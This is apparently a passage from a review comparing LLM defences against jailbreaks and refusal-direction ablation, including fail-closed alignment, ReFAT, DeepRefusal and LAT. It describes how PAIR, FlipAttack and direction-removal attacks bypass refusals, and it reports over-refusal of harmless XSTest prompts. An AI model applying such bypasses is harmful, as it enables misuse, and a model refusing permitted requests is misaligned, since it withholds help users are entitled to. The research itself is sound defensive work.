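The span of a list of directions is everything that can be reached by adding multiples of them together. To remove it, one first finds perpendicular vectors of length 1 that cover the same span and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. The edited activation is

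$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - QQ^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}.$$

With a single direction, $Q$ is just $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the formula becomes the zeroing operation that Arditi and colleagues used.

Suppose the first round found $\mathbf{r}_1 = (1,0,0)$, the next found $\mathbf{r}_2 = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (2,3,4)$. The two directions span the plane of the first two coordinates, so removing the span leaves $(0,0,4)$. A model that refuses on this activation has to use the third coordinate.

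Removing only $\mathbf{r}_2$ gives a different result. The component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{r}_2$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the removal subtracts $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$ and leaves

$$(2,3,4) - (2.5,\,2.5,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,4).$$

This activation still has a component of $-0.5$ along $\mathbf{r}_1$. That component depends on the original activation, so it carries information the model can use.

Removing the directions one after the other doesn't solve the problem either, unless they are perpendicular. Removing $\mathbf{r}_1$ first turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $(0,3,4)$, and then removing $\mathbf{r}_2$ gives $(-1.5,\,1.5,\,4)$. The second step puts back a component along $\mathbf{r}_1$ almost as large as the original, with the opposite sign. Converting the directions to perpendicular vectors first avoids this. Here $\mathbf{r}_2$ without its overlap with $\mathbf{r}_1$ is $(0,1,0)$, and removing $(1,0,0)$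 and $(0,1,0)$ in either order leaves $(0,0,4)$.

Removing the whole span also stops the model from alternating between directions. If each round removed only the latest direction, training could move the refusal signal from $\mathbf{r}_1$ to $\mathbf{r}_2$ in one round and back to $\mathbf{r}_1$ in the next. This could satisfy the loss in every round without the model ever being able to refuse through both directions at once.

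### Results under prompt attacks

Coalson and Hong trained five chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them with six prompt attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written templates, PAP and FlipAttack). They started from 200 harmful requests, or 100 for GCG on the largest model, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they optimised new prompts against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing prompts optimised against the original model. The templates, PAP and FlipAttack don't adapt to the target.

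For comparison, the researchers used CAT, LAT, DeepRefusal and augmented refusal training (refusal training with harmful prefixes). They used released models where these existed and otherwise followed the published training recipes. They left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its results. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the six attacks.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B | Average |
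|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 10.9 | 40.9 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Refusal training with prefixes | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 39.6 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| CAT | 8.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| LAT | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest overall average and does better than DeepRefusal on all five models, but LAT does better than fail-closed alignment on Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. The high average for refusal training comes mostly from Gemma-2 9B, where the training barely changed the model's behaviour. Without that model, refusal training would average 4.0%, compared with 0.9% for fail-closed alignment.

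Coalson and Hong used a bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to the choice of prompts. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the overall averages each time. Fail-closed alignment led DeepRefusal by 1.61 percentage points (95% interval 1.09 to 2.13), and its leads over CAT and refusal training were also clearly significant. Its lead over LAT was 0.44 points, and the interval just included zero ($p = 0.051$ after correcting for the four comparisons).

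These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because the bootstrap resamples the prompts but keeps the models, attacks and training runs fixed. Training with another random seed might shift the averages by more than the 0.44 points that separate fail-closed alignment from LAT.

### One attack decides the ranking

Most of fail-closed alignment's lead over the other methods comes from the PAIR attack. Averaged over the five models, PAIR succeeded 2.3% of the time against fail-closed alignment, 9.3% against LAT, 10.9% against DeepRefusal, 12.1% against refusal training and 17.7% against CAT. The gap is widest on Gemma-2 9B, where PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time against fail-closed alignment and at least 17.5% against every other method.

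Leaving PAIR out changes the ranking. Over the remaining five attacks, fail-closed alignment averages 1.5%, DeepRefusal 1.7% and LAT 0.6%. So the evidence that removing several directions beats removing one depends heavily on PAIR. PAIR is an important attack, though, because it needs no access to the weights and its prompts are in ordinary language.

PAIR often hides a request inside fiction. One prompt told Llama-2 7B to play a journalist writing a fictional report about a virus outbreak, which could serve as fake news. The models trained with the comparison methods all wrote the article, while the fail-closed model refused. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning more refusal features widens the range of things the model treats as harmful. This is plausible but untested. A model could also resist such prompts by refusing fiction more often in general, which could be tested with harmless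 stories written in the same style.

The defense fails most clearly against FlipAttack, which has the model decode a scrambled request. The attack succeeded on 21.5% of requests against the fail-closed version of Gemma-2 9B, compared with 82.0% before training and 0.0% with either LAT or DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that a larger model is better at decoding the scrambled text, but note that the still larger Qwen2.5 14B was much less vulnerable (3.0%). The explanation also doesn't account for why LAT and DeepRefusal worked on the same Gemma model, unless those methods made it worse at decoding.

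Another possibility is that the model recognizes the harm only while decoding the request, after it has begun to cooperate. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, but fail-closed alignment, as described, does not. Refusal training with harmful prefixes didn't help against FlipAttack, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because that training had little effect of any kind on Gemma-2 9B. Adding harmful prefixes to fail-closed alignment would be a better test.

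The other successful attacks also suggest that the routes share a weakness. Where PAIR worked, the model failed to detect the harm in the disguised request. A few PAP prompts succeeded in the same way, by hiding the request's purpose behind a persuasive reframing. Fail-closed alignment trains the model to refuse plain harmful requests in more than one way, but nothing in the training loop directly trains it to recognize disguised ones. GCG failed, although its suffixes often got the model to begin by agreeing. The model then refused, much as the ReFAT models did under the removal attack.

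### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and Coalson and Hong keep the one with the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out harmful prompts. These prompts are separate from the test set, so the selection can't fit the test requests. It could still give the method an advantage over the other defences, which come from released models or standard recipes and weren't selected this way.

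The size of the advantage depends on the kind of prompts among the 50. If they are plain requests, selection can achieve little, because the final models gave harmful answers to 0.0% of plain requests in the main test and many checkpoints would tie. If they include the attacks used in the test, selection would favour a checkpoint that happens to resist those attacks. But with 50 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 2 points, so small differences between good checkpoints would be mostly noise.

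The results for Gemma-2 2B suggest that any advantage is small. In a test of how many rounds the method needs, the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and the human-written templates fell to 1.2% by the seventh round, compared with 1.7% for the version in the main comparison. If both figures come from the same run, the selected checkpoint was not the one that performed best on the test attacks. A gain of a few tenths of a percentage point could still affect the comparison with LAT, but it would not explain the larger differences from DeepRefusal or CAT.

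Coalson and Hong also justify two of their settings, the ten rounds and $\lambda = 1$, with results on Gemma-2 2B under attacks that appear in the main comparison. This overlap may have slightly favoured their method on that model. But their method also beats DeepRefusal on the other four models, so tuning on Gemma-2 2B is unlikely to have produced the overall result. The fairest check would give each method the same number of checkpoints, select among them with the same held-out prompts, and test the selected checkpoints on attacks not used to tune any method.

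### What each part contributes

The component tests also use Gemma-2 2B and the same four attacks, which together succeeded 54.8% of the time before training. The most important test removes only the latest direction in each round. This made the attack success rate about five times as high as with the full method, while compliance with harmless requests and general accuracy stayed within about 3 points. Coalson and Hong say this happens because the model can reuse earlier directions and so concentrates refusal in fewer of them.

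Removing one direction at a time would give a rate of roughly 8% (five times 1.7%), which is already most of the reduction from 54.8%. But 8% would be worse than any of the four comparison methods, which average between 3.4% and 4.8% on this model and these attacks. The method therefore outperforms them only when it removes the whole span. The weaker version still repeats the search and the fine-tuning, so fail-closed alignment is unlikely to work merely because ten rounds involve a lot of training.

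The gradient search matters less for robustness. Replacing RDO with the ordinary difference in means gave an attack success rate of 0.9%, no worse than the full method, but general accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Coalson and Hong think the difference in means may overlap with harmless concepts, so removing it disrupts them too. On this evidence, RDO is worth using because it preserves the model's other abilities.

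The KL penalty keeps the model from reaching a low attack success rate by refusing most requests. Without it, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests. At $\lambda = 2$, the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time and the model complied with 94.5% of harmless requests.

Coalson and Hong normally train each model on its own answers. In one component test, they instead used a fixed set of answers, taken from Llama-3 8B for the harmful and XSTest requests and from the Alpaca data for the rest. Compared with the fixed set, training on the model's own answers gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate and 5.6% higher compliance with harmless requests. They suspect that fixed answers lead the model to learn another model's style along with the refusals.

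If the 46.8% reduction is relative, as seems likely, the version with fixed answers had an attack success rate of about 3%, close to refusal training with harmful prefixes (3.4%) and DeepRefusal (3.6%) on the same model and attacks. Much of the lead on Gemma-2 2B may therefore come from better training answers, which the other methods could use too. Training DeepRefusal on each model's own answers would separate the effect of better answers from that of removing several directions.

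The wording of the refusals could play a part as well. Labunets found in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that the training loss on the first token of the refusals largely explains where the refusal direction ends up. If most refusals begin the same way, the weight updates push the activations in nearly the same direction, and refusal becomes concentrated there. Labunets measures this with the stable rank of a matrix $A$ of gradients or activation changes,

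$$\text{stable rank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of the change along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal strengths give 3. More varied openings can raise the stable rank, which is how Labunets explains their protection against ablation.

Varying the openings is much simpler than running ten rounds of search and removal. But a high stable rank shows only that training changed the model along several directions. The spread model in the example above was changed this way, and it fails when it loses either of its directions. Fail-closed alignment trains directly for the stronger property of refusing even when all the directions found so far are removed. The two approaches are compatible. Comparing the openings in Gemma-2 2B's own refusals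 with those in the fixed set would show whether variety helps to explain the benefit of self-written answers.

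## What the training costs

ReFAT and DeepRefusal need little more computation than refusal training, which is part of the appeal of ablation training. The trained models mostly keep their general ability. The effect on harmless requests is harder to judge because the results differ widely between models and between the teams that measured them.

### Passes through the model

A forward pass runs the model on a batch of text. A backward pass computes gradients, which show how to change the weights or the input to lower the loss. The number of passes of each kind is a rough measure of compute that doesn't depend on the hardware. Yu and colleagues give the counts per weight update for refusal training, ReFAT, CAT, LAT and R2D2. Coalson and Hong add counts for DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment. The table's last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

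| Training | Forward | Backward | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fail-closed alignment | about 2 | about 2 | 4 | 6 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 2,572 | 2,578 |

CAT, LAT and R2D2 take more compute because they search for an attack. CAT improves its noise over ten steps, each with a forward pass to measure the loss and a backward pass to find how the noise should change. Updating the weights takes one more of each, for a total of 11 forward and 11 backward passes. R2D2 searches over tokens, so it has to run the model on many candidate prompts. Its count of passes is consistent with five search steps, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, plus one forward and one backward pass to update the weights. This search is still shorter than a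 full GCG attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), who introduced CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, say that a single full attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

ReFAT runs no search, so its only extra forward passes are those that recompute the refusal directions. This takes 64 prompts every fourth step, or 16 per step on average. With a batch size of 32, that adds half a forward pass per step, for a total of 1.5, which Yu and colleagues list for all three models. But Gemma 7B was trained with a batch size of 8, so the same 16 prompts add two passes, and its total should be about 3. The real overhead is somewhat smaller in both cases because these prompts have no answers attached and are shorter than the training examples.

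Yu and colleagues say that ReFAT is 1,700 times cheaper than R2D2 in total forward and backward passes. That ratio holds only for forward passes ($2566/1.5 \approx 1711$). With backward passes included, it is

$$\frac{2566+6}{1.5+1} \approx 1030,$$

and the weighted sums give about 740. The rule of thumb behind the weighted sums suits full fine-tuning, where the backward pass computes gradients for every weight. ReFAT uses LoRA instead. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates training costs in arithmetic operations, and its formula for CAT treats a backward pass under LoRA as about as expensive as a forward pass. On that basis, 1,030 is the best of the three ratios. Against CAT and LAT, ReFAT is about 9 times cheaper with either sum, close to the factor of 10 that Yu and colleagues report.

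The corrections make little practical difference, since R2D2 uses far more compute than the other methods however the passes are counted. ReFAT uses about 25% more compute than refusal training (2.5 passes instead of 2). None of the methods requires extra compute after training.

### The cost of a whole training run

Total computation also depends on the number of updates. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's whole training takes 299 times as much computation as CAT's, although the ratio per update is only about 117. R2D2 presumably made more than twice as many updates as CAT.

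DeepRefusal training takes little compute, both per update and in total. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie and colleagues report that it took about 45 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, for one pass through roughly 6,500 examples, or about 400 updates. The developer must also select the refusal direction once, before training.

Fail-closed alignment seems to need little compute per update, but it goes through its data up to ten times. Coalson and Hong say it is about 5.5 times more efficient than CAT and LAT, which is the ratio of the sums in the table (22 to 4). But over ten rounds the model trains on about 97,000 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 in ReFAT's single pass. If CAT needed only one pass through a data set of ReFAT's size, ten rounds of fail-closed alignment would take about as much compute as CAT if the two passes counted per update are half-batches,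 or nearly twice as much if they are full batches. The count also seems to leave out the original model's predictions on harmless prompts, which the KL penalty needs, and it treats the search for each new direction as negligible.

Removing more directions adds almost no time. Coalson and Hong timed the removal on random activations of the size found in an 8-billion-parameter model. One call took 0.059 milliseconds with one direction and 0.070 milliseconds with ten. Nearly all of the increase came from adding the second direction.

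They also suggest cutting the method's training compute about eightfold by stopping after six or seven rounds, using LoRA, and using a quarter of the data in each round. On Gemma-2 2B, using less data raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 2.2%, close to DeepRefusal's 2.5%. The reduced version therefore loses most of its lead over DeepRefusal, which needs even less compute.

For researchers, training takes a small share of the compute. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project took 5,200 GPU hours. Crafting jailbreak prompts for the tests took about 80% of that, and training models took only about 6%, or some 300 hours. The compute that attacks require also limits how well anyone can tune these methods, and it is why Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT on only 40 requests. Efficient training matters more to a developer who trains large models or retrains often.

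### General ability

Fine-tuning on refusals can make a model worse at ordinary tasks even without ablation, so the fairest way to measure how much ablation itself harms performance is to compare it with refusal training on the same data. The table gives scores on MT-Bench (out of 10). The two teams' original scores for the same models differ by up to 1.2 points, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

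| Method and model | Original model | Refusal training | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama-3 8B | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.98 |
| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | 7.02 | 6.70 | 6.94 |
| ReFAT, Gemma 7B | 6.60 | 6.46 | 6.53 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3 8B | 6.89 | 6.27 | 5.94 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-2 7B | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.71 |
| DeepRefusal, Mistral 7B | 6.55 | 5.33 | 5.65 |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.63 |

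ReFAT lost at most 0.26 points and did slightly better than refusal training on all three models. Its MMLU scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original models' and were at least as high as refusal training's. So on these tests, ablation itself did not measurably lower scores.

DeepRefusal's losses are larger. It lowered Llama-3 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "minimal degradation". But refusal training alone produced about two thirds of that drop. Averaged over the four models, the score was 5.98 before training, 5.22 after refusal training and 5.23 after DeepRefusal. The ablation seems to have had little effect on average, and the damage probably came from the fine-tuning data or settings that both versions shared.

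This damage barely showed on MMLU, where DeepRefusal's scores stayed within a point of the original models'. This may be because MMLU only requires the model to choose among four options, while MT-Bench scores depend partly on the style and fullness of an answer. Benchmarks can also miss damage because of how prompts are formatted. Xhonneux and colleagues note that earlier evaluations used the chat template for safety tests but not for ability tests. When they used it for ordinary requests too, the R2D2 model refused many of them.

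Xie and colleagues also tested grade-school mathematics with GSM8k. On Llama-3 8B, the score fell from 75.4% to 72.4% with DeepRefusal and to 70.5% with refusal training. They contrast this with a drop to 42.84% for circuit breakers, but that figure is probably a copying error. The table gives circuit breakers the same MMLU and GSM8k scores (58.82 and 42.84) on Llama-3 as on Mistral, where they are close to the original model's scores.

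For fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong measured accuracy on six benchmarks of reading, common sense and science. The average over five models fell from 63.4% to 62.9%, and the average MT-Bench score fell from 6.6 to 6.3. DeepRefusal kept nearly the same accuracy (62.8%) in their tests but scored only 5.8 on MT-Bench. Refusal training with harmful prefixes did worst on both, with 55.4% and 4.9. Using each model's own answers as training targets may explain part of fail-closed alignment's advantage on MT-Bench. Their component test of fixed answers doesn't settle this because they reported only accuracy for it, not an MT-Bench score.

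### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist attacks by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. The usual check for this is XSTest, which includes harmless prompts such as how to kill a computer process. Coalson and Hong gave every model 50 of these prompts and searched the responses for refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model answered, so higher is better.

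| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training with prefixes | 30 | 26 | 40 | 100 | 98 | 58.8 |
| CAT | 20 | 18 | 64 | 72 | 58 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 10 | 60 | 76 | 74 | 86 | 61.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 60 | 70 | 34 | 62 | 72 | 59.6 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 46 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 96 | 79.6 |

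Every method made over-refusal more common on average. Fail-closed alignment increased it the least, but its models still refused about 20% of these prompts, compared with 8% for the original models. Coalson and Hong report a more favourable 88.5% compliance, but that figure averages XSTest with plain Alpaca instructions, which hardly any model refuses.

DeepRefusal's worst result is on Gemma-2 2B, which answered 34% of the XSTest prompts after training, down from 98% before. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, far too small to explain the drop. The model also refused about 10% of the plain Alpaca instructions, up from 2.5%. DeepRefusal did almost as badly on Granite-4.1 8B, a newer model from IBM, which answered 38% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 94% for the original model and 100% after fail-closed alignment. Xie and colleagues didn't train either model,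 and they chose their removal probability of 0.5 based on results from other models. Over-refusal rises with that probability, so a lower setting might suit these two better.

Xie and colleagues' own figures look better. They used 100 prompts from XSTest and 100 from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and had a judge model classify the answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused, so lower is better.

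| Training | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Refusal training with prefixes | 20.0 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |

The prefix-trained version is DeepRefusal without the ablation. Adding ablation raised over-refusal on Llama-3, lowered it sharply on Llama-2 and Mistral, and made little difference on Gemma. Xie and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but they give no figures for the original models, so this test doesn't show how much over-refusal the training as a whole added.

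ReFAT seems to cause the least over-refusal. In Yu and colleagues' tests, compliance on XSTest went from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3, from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma. The ReFAT scores were all within about a point of the scores after refusal training. The ReFAT models also refused at most 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, though this is an easy test because few exam questions sound like harmful requests.

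The XSTest figures are less certain because Yu and colleagues scored them with the same three judges they used for attack success, which are built to detect harmful answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a safety classifier will miss a refusal of a harmless request because the refusal is itself a safe answer. In its tests on Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually understated over-refusal compared with a search for refusal phrases. One of Yu and colleagues' judges is the previous version, Llama Guard 2. HarmBench's classifier is less prone to this error because it checks for the requested behaviour, and the combined score must register some refusals, since R2D2 lowered it to 80.0% on Mistral.

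*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) found that different detectors gave different refusal rates for the same answers, and warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can exaggerate the drop in refusals. Coalson and Hong's figures, which rely on searching for phrases, could therefore leave out refusals in unusual wording.

Brugere and colleagues avoided both problems by using a judge that looks specifically for refusals. When they retrained ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, the model answered 96.1% of harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 94.9% before training, and its MMLU score didn't change. But ReFAT gave the model little protection in the same tests, so the training may have had little effect. Similarly, in Coalson and Hong's tests, Gemma-2 9B kept a perfect XSTest score after refusal training but gained little protection against attacks.

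### Why XSTest may flatter the methods

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment all used part of XSTest for training, though the benchmark has only 250 harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 examples and tested on 100 others, while Coalson and Hong trained on 200 and tested on 50. Xie and colleagues drew a total of 500 training examples from XSTest and OR-Bench, and tested on different prompts from both.

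Keeping the test prompts out of training stops a model from passing by memorising answers, but it doesn't make the test independent of the training. XSTest repeats a few patterns, such as harmless uses of violent words. A model that has learned to answer one question about killing a computer process will probably answer similar questions, but may still refuse a harmless request of a kind that XSTest doesn't cover.

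CAT's results suggest how much training on XSTest examples could raise the score. On Llama-3 8B, CAT scored 96.6% in Yu and colleagues' comparison, where its training data included the XSTest examples. It scored 18% in Coalson and Hong's comparison, where they used either a released model or the published recipe, which trains on general conversations to preserve ordinary use. The scoring and other training details also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to XSTest training. Still, such training probably explains some of fail-closed alignment's lead over CAT on this benchmark. Comparing fail-closed alignment with DeepRefusal is fairer because both methods trained on XSTest prompts. DeepRefusal scored only 34% on Gemma-2 2B, so training on these prompts doesn't guarantee a good score.

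Some of the over-refusal may be avoidable. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2 9B with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, average compliance on XSTest and Alpaca rose from 86.1% to 94.4%. Because Alpaca compliance can't exceed 100%, XSTest compliance must have risen from 76% to at least 88%. Robustness and accuracy changed by no more than about 0.6 points. Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters limits side effects. Testing on harmless prompts from a dataset that none of the methods trained on would show whether the improvement extends beyond XSTest.

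## Whether the gains hold when others test them

Other teams have confirmed some of the gains. In their tests, DeepRefusal still stops most prompt attacks, but on some models removal attacks succeed far more often than Xie and colleagues reported. Results for ReFAT range from strong protection against removal attacks to none.

### Removal attacks on DeepRefusal

Coalson and Hong ran removal attacks on four of the models from their main comparison. They removed either the difference in means or a direction found by RDO, a gradient search. Each table cell gives both attack success rates in percent, with the difference in means first.

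| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 | 75.4 |
| Refusal training with prefixes | 1.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 | 12.1 |
| CAT | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 22.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 11.8 |
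| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 |

On Llama-3 8B, the two attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal 16.0% and 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% in Xie and colleagues' own test. On Llama-2 7B, Xie and colleagues reported the higher rate, 36.9% with the model's own direction, while Coalson and Hong found at most 2.5%. If one team had a stronger attack or a stricter judge, the results for both models should have shifted the same way. The outcome probably depends on which direction each team's procedure happened to pick in the trained model. The higher figure is the safer guide for each model, since an attacker can keep whichever direction works best.

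CAT and refusal training with prefixes both did better than DeepRefusal on Llama-3, although neither removes the refusal direction during training. Yu and colleagues had presented ReFAT as the only effective defence against removal, partly because the attack still succeeded 36.5% of the time against their CAT-trained Llama-3. The results for refusal training with prefixes are even harder to reconcile, because removal still succeeded about 77% of the time after such training in Xie and colleagues' component test on Llama-3.

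A likely explanation is that some versions of the training push much harder towards refusal. Coalson and Hong's prefix-trained and CAT versions of Llama-3 refused most of the harmless XSTest prompts, while their DeepRefusal version and Xie and colleagues' prefix-trained model refused far fewer harmless prompts. A model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous may keep refusing after losing part of its refusal signal. But over-refusal can't explain every case, because on Gemma-2 2B, CAT answered more of the harmless prompts than DeepRefusal did and still resisted the RDO attack much better.

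A model can learn to resist removal of its refusal direction without being trained under ablation. Training with ablation may still help where ordinary training has little effect. On Gemma-2 9B, refusal training with prefixes left the model vulnerable to removal, while DeepRefusal cut attack success rates to 9.0% and 6.5%.

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average, but removing a newly found RDO direction still worked on 17.0% of requests to its Llama-3 model. Although training had included up to ten rounds of the same search, one more search on the finished model could still find a direction that affected refusal.

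DeepRefusal's protection against prompt attacks held up better. Besides the six attacks in their main comparison, Coalson and Hong sent up to 7,200 random variations of each request. At least one variation worked for 98% of requests on the original Llama-2 7B and for 24% after DeepRefusal. On Gemma-2 2B, the rate fell from 82% to 8%. On the newer Granite-4.1 8B, DeepRefusal lowered the average success rate of the six main attacks from 46.0% to 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed alignment, but with much more over-refusal.

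### Attempts to reproduce ReFAT

ReFAT has no official code, and Coalson and Hong could not reproduce its results reliably. Muhamed and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their decoy method. They used publicly released weights for Llama-3 8B and trained five other models with ReFAT themselves, trying three to five settings on each. The table shows each measure before and after ReFAT. The removal column gives attack success rates in percent, and the other columns describe the models without an attack.

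| Model | Removal | MT-Bench | XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1 → 4.4 | 7.89 → 7.37 | 94.8 → 60.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9 → 0.0 | 7.92 → 6.60 | 98.0 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 → 8.4 | 6.78 → 6.12 | 94.8 → 97.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 66.5 → 7.4 | 8.35 → 7.32 | 80.4 → 77.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 → 57.6 | 7.51 → 6.58 | 94.0 → 96.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 → 52.9 | 7.78 → 2.84 | 96.8 → 95.6 |

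ReFAT protected four of the six models well against this attack. On Mistral, the result was much weaker than the 21.1% that Yu and colleagues reported. On GLM-4, the training ruined the model's ordinary answers and gave little protection. The quality losses were also larger than in the original tests, where ReFAT never lowered MT-Bench scores by more than 0.26 points.

The XSTest result on Llama-3 is far below the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues reported. They may have released weights from a different training run, and their judges may have missed some refusals.

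ReFAT's loss allows a shortcut in which the model learns to refuse whenever its activations look edited. Muhamed and colleagues ran MT-Bench, whose questions are harmless, on the ReFAT version of Llama-3 while removing the refusal direction, and the score fell to 2.46. A model that had learned the shortcut would score about this badly, but so would one that the edit had broken, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Muhamed and colleagues treat it as a collapse in quality and conclude that ReFAT's low attack success rate comes partly from that. Either way, the attacker gets a poor model, which does hinder misuse, but the training was meant to produce a model that refuses only harmful requests.

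Stronger removal attacks succeeded much more often against the same model, up to 85.3% of the time, close to the 88.7% for the original.

The results under prompt attacks are mixed. In Muhamed and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeded on 30.6% of requests against ReFAT and 27.7% against the original Llama-3, so the training gave no protection against GCG. Yu and colleagues had reported that ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 13.3%. The new result is consistent with Xie and colleagues' component test, in which ablation without harmful prefixes left GCG's success rate at 50%. ReFAT did reduce PAIR's success rate from 55.1% to 30.0%, the lowest of any defence in the comparison, including Muhamed and colleagues' own.

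### A benchmark on eight models

Brugere and colleagues object to training against an estimated direction. They argue that after ReFAT or DeepRefusal, harmful and harmless prompts still produce activations that are easy to tell apart, so an attacker can compute a new difference in means from the trained model and remove that direction instead.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts also controls refusal. A direction can separate them perfectly without affecting whether the model refuses. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with INSEP, the team's own defence, one direction still separated the two groups almost without error, yet removing it barely increased harmful answers. An attacker can use separability to find a direction to try, but has to test whether removing it works.

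Their benchmark provides such tests. The team trained INSEP and six published defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then ran four removal attacks and a prefilling attack. For three of the removal attacks, they combined three training runs of each defence with three separate estimates of the attack, giving nine results per model, whereas most earlier studies report a single training run. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

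A broken model also gets a low harm score, so the team ranked the defences by a composite:

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\,\text{directness},\,1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\Big(1,\,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\Big).$$

Harm here is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the request. For ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, average harm was 0.70, the lowest of the three behaviour scores was 0.96, and MMLU didn't change. The composite is therefore about $0.30\times0.96\times1\approx0.29$, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

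The table shows averages over the models. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and the sections below explain ART and AMRA.

| Training | Harm: difference in means removed | Harm: four removal attacks | Harm: prefilling | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| LAT | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
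| Circuit breakers | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

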